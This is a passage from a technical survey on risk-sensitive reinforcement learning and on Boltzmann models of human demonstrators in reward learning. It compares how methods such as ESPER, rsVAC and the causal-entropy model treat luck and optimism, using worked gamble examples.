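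Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column with probability 20%, and some of the data came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the agent earned 1 for making a tile of 128. They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method based on value functions. The best possible average return was 1 in each task:

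| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for Decision Transformer in Connect Four. In the text, its average return is at most 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. ESPER performs better whichever figure is correct. As the theory predicts, Decision Transformer did no better in the game 2048 when trained on all 5 million frames than when trained on 5% of them. On the gambling task, versions of ESPER whose group labels revealed more about future states also performed worse.

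These tests used only three random seeds, and Paster and colleagues designed the tasks to make luck matter. They note that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics and that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. CQL, which learns average values, scored perfectly on the gambling task, which suggests that ESPER's grouping isn't necessary for avoiding this error.

Some of Decision Transformer's failures have causes other than luck. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0 on all four medium and large AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, while implicit Q-learning scored between 39.6 and 71.2. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that such tasks require the agent to combine parts of different runs, something that methods limited to imitating recorded behavior do badly.

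The damage from filtering also depends on the rewards. Keeping only the highest returns creates a preference for long shots when runs can earn different amounts, but keeping only the runs that passed doesn't create one under the pass/fail rewards discussed earlier.

### Learning an optimistic model on purpose

Some algorithms use exponential utility deliberately and let the user choose between seeking and avoiding risk. In the papers below, a positive setting makes the agent risk-seeking and a negative one makes it cautious. Some papers use the temperature as the setting and others use its inverse, so all settings here are given as temperatures.

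Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, present a method called rsVAC that learns two models of the environment. One model, p, fits the observed transitions and rewards. The other, q, may depart from p to improve the agent's prospects, subject to a KL penalty. The algorithm alternates between improving q for the current policy and improving the policy inside q. For a risk-seeking agent, it maximizes

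E_q[R] − α KL(q‖p)

over both. This is the variational bound again, but with the dynamics free to change. It also lets q alter random rewards, which earlier inference methods usually treated as deterministic. There is no penalty for changing the policy in this bound, so its maximum is the best achievable exponential utility. (In practice, rsVAC adds an entropy bonus to help the agent explore.) For a cautious agent, q makes the outcomes worse instead of better. Granados and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm, VMBPO, also learns an altered model but allows only risk-seeking.

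Three actions illustrate how the temperature setting changes an agent's choice. The first pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, the second pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the third always pays 1. An agent that maximizes average reward chooses the second, which averages 2. A risk-seeking agent switches to the first when its temperature falls below about 5.3, and a cautious agent switches to the third when its temperature is between about −1.6 and 0.

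In a larger test, the agent moved within a square with sides 14 units long. The reward for leaving through the bottom increased toward the corners, up to 100, but leaving through either side carried a penalty of 100. Random noise affected each move. At a setting of 2, the agent mostly left within 1.4 units of a side wall, while at −2 it mostly stayed within 2.8 units of the center. At a setting of 100, which is nearly neutral, it usually left somewhere in between.

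Granados and colleagues also modified three simulated robot tasks by adding noise to the reward in part of the space. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so an agent maximizing only average reward would gain nothing by avoiding it. Across ten random seeds, the risk-averse versions of rsVAC learned to avoid the noisy regions and earned higher returns than the other risk-averse methods. This tests risk attitude more directly than most of the experiments above, because the noise changes the variance of the return but not its mean.

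### Exponentiating the value itself

An agent that estimates a risk-sensitive value without a model can have the opposite problem: it is less risk-seeking than intended if it takes the logarithm too early. Suppose it observes n payoffs from the gamble, averages their exponentials and uses the logarithm of that average as its estimate. With only one payoff, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the estimate is 1.5 on average. It averages 2.26 with two payoffs and 3.63 with ten, and approaches 3.81 only as n grows.

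*Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this by exponentiating both sides of the Bellman equation. With Z = exp(Q/α), the equation for a fixed policy becomes

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) × E[Z(s',a')]

The right-hand side is now an ordinary average, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. But Z can be enormous. At α = 1, a return of 200 gives a Z of about 10⁸⁷.

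Granados and Pacheco's risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic, rsEAC, makes this calculation more stable. Its network outputs the logarithm of Z, and the algorithm rescales and clips the gradients. They compared it with learning Z directly on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, at settings of 1, 10, −1 and −10. Learning Z directly produced an optimal policy at only one setting, but the stabilized version did so at all four. Because CartPole is deterministic, this comparison tests numerical stability, not how the agent treats luck.

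One experiment tested risk sensitivity in a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff, where each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and falling carried a penalty of 10. The agent learned Z in a table, without the stabilized network. With the risk parameter set to 1, it walked along the edge of the cliff, and at −1 it took a longer path away from it. At −0.1, the values became so extreme that the agent couldn't reach the goal. In three robot tasks with noisy regions, rsEAC avoided the noise and outperformed an earlier actor-critic method for exponential utility in all three. It did about as well overall as a mean-variance method, and better on the most complex robot.

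Another method shows that a risk setting may not do what its name suggests. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, start from the optimistic backup and use the KL identity to replace its soft maximum with a bound that contains an adjustable model q. But they train q to predict the observed transitions, so it converges to the true dynamics instead of the tilted ones. They acknowledge that, once q matches the true dynamics, their critic performs ordinary value learning with an extra entropy term. Converted into units of reward, its equation is

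V(s) = r(s) − γαH(s) + γE[V(s')]

where H(s) is the entropy of the next state under the current policy. The premium for luck has disappeared. With a positive α the formula penalizes unpredictable transitions, and with a negative α it rewards them. That is almost the reverse of what the two settings should do.

Their experiments don't establish how much this matters. In CliffWalking, a grid task similar to the one above but with deterministic transitions, paths averaged 17.0 steps at a setting of −100 and 15.0 at 100. They attribute the longer path to caution, but the entropy term could also lengthen the path because it rewards the cautious agent for moving unpredictably.

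Investment policies trained on stock prices from 2013 to 2019 were tested on prices from 2021 to 2023. The three cautious settings gained between 22% and 46%, while the three risk-seeking ones lost between 50% and 85%. The risk-neutral version lost the most, 90%, so risk-seeking can't fully explain the losses. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a cautious agent kept an adult patient's blood glucose stable, while a risk-neutral agent trained with soft actor-critic drove it to a fatal level. It is hard to attribute this difference to risk attitude because the two agents used different algorithms.

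### A test for hidden risk-seeking

An algorithm can treat a lucky outcome as evidence of a good action if it applies an exponential, a maximum or a filter to the observed next state or return before averaging over next states for a given state and action. A soft maximum over actions is harmless if it comes after that average. To check an algorithm, a reader can trace the observed next state or return to the first step that isn't a sum or an average, and see whether that step comes before or after the average over next states.

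Whether an algorithm is risk-seeking also depends on what it averages and which probabilities it uses. The squared error in rsEAC computes an average of exponentials, while the critic in rsVAC averages ordinary values over transitions from the altered model. Both algorithms are risk-seeking at positive settings, as their designers intended, although a quick look at either loss function might suggest otherwise.

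When the code is hard to follow, one can test the algorithm by training it on two gambles with the same mean of 1.5. The running gamble pays 5 with probability 0.3, and a riskier one pays 15 with probability 0.1. With enough data, an algorithm that averages over luck first will give them the same value. At α = 1, the optimistic backup gives 3.81 for the running gamble and 12.70 for the riskier one.

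## Three Boltzmann models of a human demonstrator

Reward learning, the wider field that includes inverse reinforcement learning, also uses the formulas for choosing actions to model people. If the model treats a person as more optimistic about luck than they are, the learner will misinterpret their choices. This error can matter a great deal in practice. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips.

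### Why the models include noise

The simplest rule is that people always choose the best action, but a learner that assumes this can be badly misled by a single mistake. Suppose the learner observes a person's choices in the running example. It is given that the safe action is worth 2 and that the gamble wins 30% of the time, but not how much the person values the prize. If the person gambles once, the learner infers that the prize is worth at least 6.67, because 0.3 × 6.67 = 2. If the person also plays safe once, it infers that the prize is worth exactly 6.67. If the prize is actually worth 5 and the person gambled on a whim, the learner has overestimated its value.

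A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value/α). Any choice is possible, so each one shifts the learner's estimate without ruling anything out. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify this rule on the grounds that it has the highest entropy among all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount.

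The Boltzmann rule is much older than reward learning. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice. Luce's axiom implies that the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Making desirability exponential in reward gives the Boltzmann rule.

Econometricians arrived at the same formula without assuming mistakes. They assume that people always pick the option with the highest utility, but that an observer sees only part of each option's utility. The rest is a private shock. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, these choices follow the Boltzmann rule. The scale of the shocks plays the role of α. In the running example at α = 1, the person gambles whenever the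 shocks favor the gamble by more than 0.5, which happens 38% of the time.

Luce's theory describes choices among separate options, each with its own value. When a problem has several steps and random outcomes, a modeler also has to decide what counts as an option and how to value an option whose result is random. Researchers have answered these questions in three ways, and all three of the resulting models are called "Boltzmann".

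### The three models

| Model | What the person chooses | Probability proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Path model | a whole trajectory | exp(R/α) × the product of its transition probabilities |
| Causal-entropy model | an action | exp(Q/α), with Q from the corrected backup |
| Optimal-value model | an action | exp(Q*/α), with Q* from the ordinary Bellman equation |

The path model is the 2008 formula of Ziebart and colleagues for random environments, and it uses the optimistic backup. It describes a person who acts as if they could partly choose to have good luck.

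The causal-entropy model is the replacement derived earlier by letting actions depend only on what has already happened. It is also the standard model in econometrics, where it is called dynamic discrete choice. In that setting, the soft maximum covers actions but not next states because of when the person sees each. The person sees the private shocks before acting, so they can take whichever action has the highest value once its shock is added. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best option is exactly α log (sum over a of exp(Q(s,a)/α)). The person sees the next state only after acting, so they have to average over it. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (2025) shows that the two fields' equations are identical when α = 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes the two fields' models as the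 same probabilistic model under different names.

Ziebart and colleagues associate the optimal-value model with Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. Q* is the expected return from taking an action now and acting perfectly afterwards. The person in this model therefore always plans as though their later choices will be perfect, even though they make those choices noisily too.

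The person in the causal-entropy model foresees their own randomness but doesn't count it as a loss. Suppose one route leads to a sure reward of 2, and another leads to a second choice between 2 and 0, with α = 1. In the optimal-value model both routes are worth 2, so the person takes each half the time. Someone who expected to pick the worse option 12% of the time, and counted that as a loss, would value the second route at 1.76 and take it 44% of the time. In the causal-entropy model the second route is worth 2.13, and the person takes it 53% of the time.

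With private shocks, it is reasonable to value a choice above its best option, because an option that looks worse to the observer is sometimes the one the person prefers. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, defends this valuation differently, by separating chance from choice. When the environment decides what happens, the usual axioms of expected utility apply, so the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes. When the agent decides, Pitis requires only that better options never make the agent worse off, that better actions be more likely, and that two kinds of comparison be unaffected by irrelevant alternatives: the relative odds of two actions may depend only on the difference in their values, and the probability of an action only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared.

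With at least three actions, these conditions leave only the causal-entropy model. The loss from removing an action with probability π must then be −α log(1 − π), or 0.13 for the option taken 12% of the time. Pitis calls the last condition a strong assumption and says much of the result depends on it. The proof also assumes that the average over chance extends to states where the agent still has choices to make, so it excludes the path model by assumption more than it refutes it. These assumptions are axioms for designing agents, not findings about people.

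### Where the models agree

For one choice with certain outcomes, every option has a single known reward and all three models reduce to Luce's rule. The other cases differ:

| Problem | Models that agree |
|---|---|
| One choice, certain outcomes | all three |
| One choice, random outcomes | causal entropy and optimal value |
| Several choices, deterministic dynamics | path and causal entropy |
| Several choices, random outcomes | none, in general |

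The section on causal entropy described the agreement in the third row. Gleave and Toyer prove it by showing that, with deterministic dynamics, the causal-entropy model also gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(R/α).

Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which the optimal-value model differs from the path model even though outcomes are deterministic. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. In the optimal-value model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. From B to A, the same routes branch at different places, so the probabilities change. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect.

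In Ziebart and colleagues' taxi experiment, the optimal-value model's most likely routes shared 77.3% of their distance with the real ones, slightly less than the path model's 78.8%. The path model also gave the real routes probabilities about 2.9 times as high on average (geometric mean). Some of that advantage may have come from the training, since they considered only reasonably good routes when fitting the path model.

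Treating every route as a separate option also has a drawback. If two equally good routes pass an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, a Boltzmann model over trajectories predicts that people go left half the time. Adding two more routes on the right that are nearly the same as the first lowers the prediction to a quarter. In an online study, Bobu and colleagues found that their own model, which gives less weight to trajectories with many close neighbors, better matched how people split between left and right. So the optimal-value model's prediction in the three-route problem may not be so bad, although it depends on the position of the junction, not the similarity of the routes.

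A learner that assumes the wrong one of these two models can infer the wrong reward. The earlier example offered a choice between a sure 2 and a state with ten worthless actions, which the corrected backup values at 2.30 when α = 1. A person who follows the causal-entropy model picks that state 58% of the time, while the optimal-value model predicts 12%. A learner using the optimal-value model would explain the 58% by concluding that the ten actions are worth 2.30 each, when in fact they are worth nothing and the person likes having options, or variety.

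### Inferring the prize

The running gamble involves a single decision, so the causal-entropy and optimal-value models agree on it, and the example isolates the treatment of luck. Suppose a person follows the causal-entropy model at α = 1 and the prize is worth 5 to them. The gamble is worth 1.5 to them on average, so the log odds of gambling are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and they gamble 38% of the time.

A learner sees many of these choices and wants to know the value of the prize, w. It knows the temperature, the 30% chance of winning, and that the safe action is worth 2 and losing is worth 0. It needs some such fixed points, because choices reveal only differences in value. (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* makes the same point about reference actions.) If the learner uses the causal-entropy model, it solves

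0.3w − 2 = −0.5

and gets the right answer, 5. If it uses the path model's action probabilities, it has to solve

log(0.3 exp(w) + 0.7) − 2 = −0.5

Adding 2 and taking exponentials gives 0.3 exp(w) + 0.7 = exp(1.5) = 4.48. So exp(w) = 12.6 and w = 2.53, about half the true value. A person who followed the path model with a prize of 2.53 would also gamble 38% of the time, so the fit is perfect and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

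(The much smaller figure of 0.022 in the section on causal entropy came from a different problem, in which one unknown weight multiplied both the prize and the safe reward.)

The path learner will always underestimate a prize like this one. It fits a prize whose certainty equivalent under exponential utility matches the true average value of the gamble. Since a gamble's certainty equivalent is above its average, a smaller prize is enough. The learner assumes that the person is drawn to long shots, so when they aren't, it infers that they don't much want the prize. The error grows with the size of the prize. For a large prize w, the learned value is close to 0.3w + 1.2, so a prize of 50 is learned as about 16.2. A prize with a smaller chance of winning is underestimated even more.

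With losses, the path learner errs in the other direction and overestimates them. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of a loss of 1 and otherwise has no effect. Its average value is −0.1. The path learner explains the person's mild reluctance with a loss L that satisfies log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(−L)) = −0.1, which gives L = 3.03, three times the true loss. If the true loss is more than about 1.05, no finite L is large enough to explain the person's reluctance. In the path model, a 10% risk can never lower an action's value by more than −log 0.9, or 0.105, because the other 90% still contributes 0.9 inside the logarithm, however large L is.

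A planner that maximizes expected reward using the learned prize of 2.53 values the running gamble at 0.76 and plays safe. This is the correct choice, so a test on the original problem would not reveal the error. But if the chance of winning rises to 60%, the gamble is worth 3 to the person, while the planner values it at 1.52 and still plays safe. The person then receives 1 less per decision on average. The planner gambles only when the chance of winning exceeds 79%, although 40% is enough with the true prize. It would also choose something worth 3 over getting the prize for certain.

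Using the path model for acting as well as learning doesn't fix this, because the two errors cancel only at the odds the learner observed. At odds of 60%, a path-model agent with the learned prize would gamble 52% of the time, while the person would gamble 73% of the time.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues propose a single formula for many kinds of human feedback. It has two ingredients. One is the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit. The other is a "grounding" that maps each option to a robot trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The person then chooses option c with probability proportional to

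exp(E[R | c]/α)

where the average is over the trajectories in the grounding of c. An instruction to avoid the rug, for example, grounds to all the trajectories that avoid the rug, with equal probability.

The framework correctly averages reward over chance outcomes inside the exponent. If the options are "play safe" and "gamble", and the gamble grounds to a win 30% of the time and a loss 70% of the time, its weight is exp(0.3w) and the learner recovers the true prize of 5. The framework can therefore avoid the path model's error.

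Whether it does so depends on the grounding, and Jeon and colleagues use a different one for demonstrations. They treat the person as choosing among all possible trajectories, each of which grounds to itself, so there is nothing to average. This is reasonable when the person physically guides a robot's arm and so determines the whole path. In the running gamble, it would mean that the person could choose to win. The three possible runs have weights of exp(2), exp(5) and exp(0), so at α = 1 the person should pick the winning run 95% of the time. This is even more optimistic than the path model, which multiplies each run's weight by its probability.

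To see the effect on learning, suppose the learner fits whole runs, including how they turned out. In the person's data, 62% of runs are safe, 11% are wins and 26% are losses. The learned prize is the one that makes the model's share of wins match the 11%:

| How the learner scores the data | Learned prize | Planner gambles if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward inside the exponent | 5.00 | 40% |
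| Path model, fitted to actions | 2.53 | 79% |
| Path model, fitted to whole runs | 1.24 | never |
| Every run a free choice | 0.07 | never |

In the last two rows, the learner treats the person's bad luck as further evidence that they don't care about winning.

Some ways of describing a demonstration within the framework avoid this problem. The options can be whole policies, each grounded to the trajectories it would produce, which is the policy inference described earlier, applied to a person. In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues also mention the optimal-value model, in which the options are actions and Q* replaces the reward.

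The grounding should reflect what the person knew when they chose. Someone who compares two finished trajectories knows how both turned out, so grounding each to itself is correct. But a person who switches a robot off does not know what would have happened next. Jeon and colleagues ground "do nothing" to the trajectory the robot was going to follow, which works if that trajectory is certain. If the robot was instead about to take a 10% risk of an accident, the person was comparing a stop with the whole range of possible results, so the learner should average over them.

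A learner can also wrongly average rewards inside the exponent when the uncertainty is its own. An earlier method, which Jeon and colleagues discuss, infers people's preferences from the state in which they left a room. An untrodden carpet, for example, suggests that they avoid walking on it. The robot doesn't know what they did before it arrived, so the method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state. Jeon and colleagues' version instead averages the rewards of those histories inside the exponent, and they point out that the two are not equivalent. The original seems better here, because averaging inside the exponent is meant for chance that the person faced when choosing. These people chose their path across the room, and only the robot is unsure which one it was.

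### What current work uses

The path model is still taught. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, an October 2026 textbook, first gives the formula for deterministic environments and correctly warns that it holds only there. For random environments, it then multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities and chooses the reward that makes the demonstrated trajectories most likely. Its section on the method mentions neither risk-seeking nor causal entropy. Applied to the running gamble, this method gives the prize of 1.24. A student who followed the book would do fine on road networks and in deterministic simulators, and might not notice the problem until a robot had to learn from someone whose actions had random outcomes.

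Research papers more often use the optimal-value model. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which concerns how people teach by demonstration, assumes that an expert who is doing a task without trying to teach it chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*/α). *MAVRL* (2026) generates its simulated demonstrations this way. Its simulated comparisons depend on the returns of finished segments, which is right for someone who has seen both segments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person whose estimates of Q* improve over time. It cites Luce and also Ziebart's 2010 work for the Boltzmann policy, although Ziebart's model uses soft values. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adopts reward-rational choice but treats a demonstration as a series of choices of state-action pairs instead of one choice of a trajectory.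 None of these models has the path model's preference for luck if the action values average over next states.

Papers still use "Boltzmann" for different models. Bobu and colleagues use it for choices among trajectories, and Pitis uses it for the policy associated with the soft Bellman equation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reserves "Boltzmann-rational" for the optimal-value model and treats causal entropy as a separate assumption. It lists these two and perfect optimality as the standard models in the field, and doesn't include the path model.

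Confusing even the two standard noisy models can lead a learner to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which mistakes a learner can make about the person and still learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly. It proves that a learner that uses the optimal-value model can be wrong about the temperature but nothing else. If the learned reward only has to have the right optimal policies, more mistakes are harmless, but using the optimal-value model for a person who follows the causal-entropy model is still harmful. This is because a causal-entropy person may often take suboptimal actions, like the person who preferred ten worthless options to a sure 2.

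These theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't by themselves establish how large the errors are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the learned reward, though this doesn't show that they typically do. In the running gamble, how much the learner loses depends on the stakes, the odds, the temperature, and whether the planner later faces the same odds as the person did.

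## What mistaken assumptions about optimism do to reward learning

The path learner in the last section assumed that a neutral person was optimistic about luck, so it undervalued the prize. A learner can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the person follows the optimistic backup at α = 1 and the prize is worth 5 to them. They gamble 86% of the time, with log odds of 1.81. A learner that uses the causal-entropy model solves 0.3w − 2 = 1.81 and estimates the prize's worth at 12.7.

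The harm this does depends on why the person gambles. If they misjudge the odds, a planner that uses the learned prize will repeat their mistake, because it gambles whenever the chance of winning exceeds 16%. If they simply like risk, they want to take the gamble at 30%. But even then the planner would turn down a sure 10 to get them a prize worth 5.

### Simulated optimists

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how biases like this affect reward learning. All of their people were simulated. Experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person, and they can't observe what the person truly values in order to check the learner's answer. Chan and colleagues therefore started with the ordinary Bellman equation and changed one part of it at a time. Their optimist plans with

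V(s) = max over a of E_q[r(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

q(s') ∝ p(s'|s,a) exp(ω(r(s,a,s') + γV(s')))

With ω = 1/α, these are the tilted dynamics that come from conditioning on success. But this person's values are even more optimistic than those under exponential utility, because they include no KL penalty for the better odds. At ω = 1, this person values the running gamble at 4.92 instead of 3.81. When ω is small, their bonus for luck is ω times the variance, twice the bonus under exponential utility.

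Another of the simulated biases, the "illusion of control", is easy to confuse with optimism. A person with this bias raises every transition probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. A large n makes the most likely outcome seem even more likely, whether it is good or bad. At n = 2, the person thinks the gamble in the running example wins only 16% of the time, so they play safe.

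The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to one of two states at random. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew exactly how the simulated person made decisions. It observed 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The score was the learner's log-loss on the true reward function. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates scores 4.16.

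With 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist with ω = 3.16, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.32. The illusion-of-control model at n = 0.1 came second, although at that setting the demonstrator thinks all outcomes are almost equally likely, which is the opposite of an illusion of control. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at a temperature of 0.1 came third. The perfectly rational demonstrator was less informative than the best version of every bias except one based on loss aversion. This comparison somewhat favors the biases, since Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each one after seeing the results.

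Their explanation is that behavior is informative when it changes with the reward. Suppose a learner knows that the prize in the running example is a whole number from 1 to 6. The gamble isn't worth taking until the prize reaches 6.67, so a perfectly rational person always plays safe and the learner finds out nothing. The optimist at ω = 1 gambles when the prize exceeds about 2.4, so the learner can tell from a single choice whether the prize is more than 2.

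Chan and colleagues found a similar case in a small grid of slippery ice with a hole and two reward cells. In some positions, a rational person moved away from the hole whichever reward was larger, while an optimist risked falling in to head for the larger one. They also prove that, in some problems, the reward can be fully inferred from some irrational behavior but not at all from rational behavior.

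An optimist's choices teach the learner more than a rational person's only in some cases, and only if the learner knows about the bias. If the possible prizes in the running example are 5 to 10, the optimist gambles whatever the prize is, so the rational person's choices are more informative.

### Why noise cannot stand in for optimism

Chan and colleagues next had the learner treat every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational at a temperature of 0.1. This assumption harmed reward learning far more than any bias did when the learner knew about it. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial beliefs.

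Data can make a learner's estimate worse. Suppose the prize is 3, but the learner initially gives 3 and 9 equal probability. The optimist at ω = 1 values the gamble at 2.69 and takes it. The learner calculates that a gamble for a prize of 3 is worth only 0.9, and that a person with a temperature of 0.1 would take it about once in 60,000 tries. After seeing one gamble, it therefore assigns almost all its probability to 9, and its log-loss rises from 0.69 to 11.

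In many cases, the learner did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. The low temperature also caused some of the damage, because it made the model treat mistakes as very unlikely. At a temperature of 1, the same gamble would have multiplied the odds in favor of 9 by only 2.7. This suggests an easier fix, which is to keep the noisy model but estimate the temperature from data.

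*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this repair with the causal-entropy model for demonstrations. Simulated people moved around a grid of colored tiles, where each color had its own reward and moves sometimes went wrong. In a calibration phase, each person gave five demonstrations for each of four known reward functions. The learner fitted a temperature to these and then inferred an unknown reward from five new demonstrations.

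Fitting the temperature instead of fixing it at 1 improved the learner's results for shortsighted people and for people who cared mostly about the most extreme reward. It did not improve them for optimists, and the results got worse as the optimism or pessimism grew stronger.

The running example shows why. Boltzmann noise can bring two options closer to being equally likely, but it can't make the worse one more likely than the better one. Optimism can. Suppose a learner calibrates on a person who follows the optimistic backup at α = 1:

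| Known prize | Person gambles | Best-fitting temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 86% | infinite |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.15 |

With a prize of 5, the noisy model can't give gambling a probability above one half, so its best fit is a person who chooses at random. A learner using this fit would learn nothing from the person's later choices. With a prize of 10, the best fit is instead a person who hardly ever makes mistakes, so no single temperature fits both prizes.

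Ghosal and colleagues found the same instability in their grids. The best-fitting temperature stayed fairly constant across reward functions for shortsighted people but varied much more for optimists. When the optimism was very strong, the noisy model fitted about equally badly under every candidate reward, so the demonstrations didn't single out the true one.

They also prove that after a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the learner assumes less noise. They advise assuming too much noise when the right amount is unknown. This limits the damage an unrecognized optimist can do, but the learner also learns less from good demonstrations.

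### How far off the learned reward can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to problems with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model of a person and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the predicted behavior only at the exact actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

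The encouraging result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, both for the person and for the learner's model. A constant c measures how strongly it curves. If π* is the person's policy and π̃ is the learner's model of it, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(π*‖π̃)

where the average covers the states that the person visits. If the person is wrong only about the dynamics and otherwise follows the causal-entropy model, then

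average of KL(π*‖π̃) ≤ 2AR_maxΔ/(1 − γ)²

Here A is the number of actions and R_max is the largest absolute value of any reward. Δ is the sum of the errors in the person's beliefs about the next state, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. The bound on the error in the learned reward shrinks to zero as Δ does.

These bounds are reassuring when the mistake is small, but they give little protection against strong optimism. With two actions, rewards of up to 5 and γ = 0.9, the second bound is 2,000Δ. At α = 1, the tilted odds in the running gamble give a Δ of 1.37, so the bound is about 2,740, which is too loose to be useful.

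The concavity assumption can also fail for an optimist. Under the optimistic backup at α = 1, the log-probability of taking the running gamble curves upwards when the prize is below about 2.07. If the prize could be that small, the theorem doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that concavity can fail even in simple navigation problems, though they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

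Their simulations fit the encouraging result. In three small grids, an agent had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and the simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance. Small differences between the demonstrators and the learner's model led to small errors in the inferred reward. But these demonstrators had an illusion of control. They underestimated the chance of an unintended move whether or not it would have helped them, so the experiment doesn't test beliefs that lean towards good outcomes.

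### Evidence from real demonstrators

Psychological research suggests that people can be biased toward either optimism or caution. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that many people overestimate their chances of good events and their control over random ones. They also cite Kahneman and Tversky's work on loss aversion, which would make people more cautious when a gamble could lead to a loss.

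The experiments with real demonstrators don't settle this question. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people steer through a colored grid with slippery controls. Fitting the temperature to each person's other demonstrations gave better results than assuming a temperature of 1. The improvement could easily reflect ordinary mistakes with a difficult interface, and the study did not measure how people valued risky moves.

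Hong and colleagues collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the reward learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The more closely the model matched the players, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. This supports the idea that better models of people improve reward learning, but misjudging gravity is different from expecting good luck, because a player can misjudge gravity even in a game with no randomness.

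A direct test would vary the odds and the payoffs separately, for example with the two gambles suggested earlier for testing algorithms, which have the same average payoff but different odds. Someone who treats luck neutrally would choose each gamble over a guaranteed payoff of 2 equally often. An optimist would prefer the longer shot, and a cautious person would avoid it.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

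People can compare two recordings of a task and pick the one they prefer, instead of demonstrating the task themselves. Ghosal and colleagues point out that false beliefs about the dynamics shouldn't affect comparisons of finished runs. Luck can still affect them, because a good decision can turn out badly.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two ways of judging a recording. Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the total reward within the segment. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones:

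regret = sum over steps of (V*(s) − Q*(s,a))

Here V* and Q* are the values under optimal behavior. Q* already averages over next states, so luck has no effect on regret. A third measure, the change in expected return, adds the value of the final state to the partial return and subtracts the value of the starting state. It counts luck, but also takes into account where the segment leads. For complete runs of the running example, the three measures are:

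| Recorded run | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble, win | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, lose | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |

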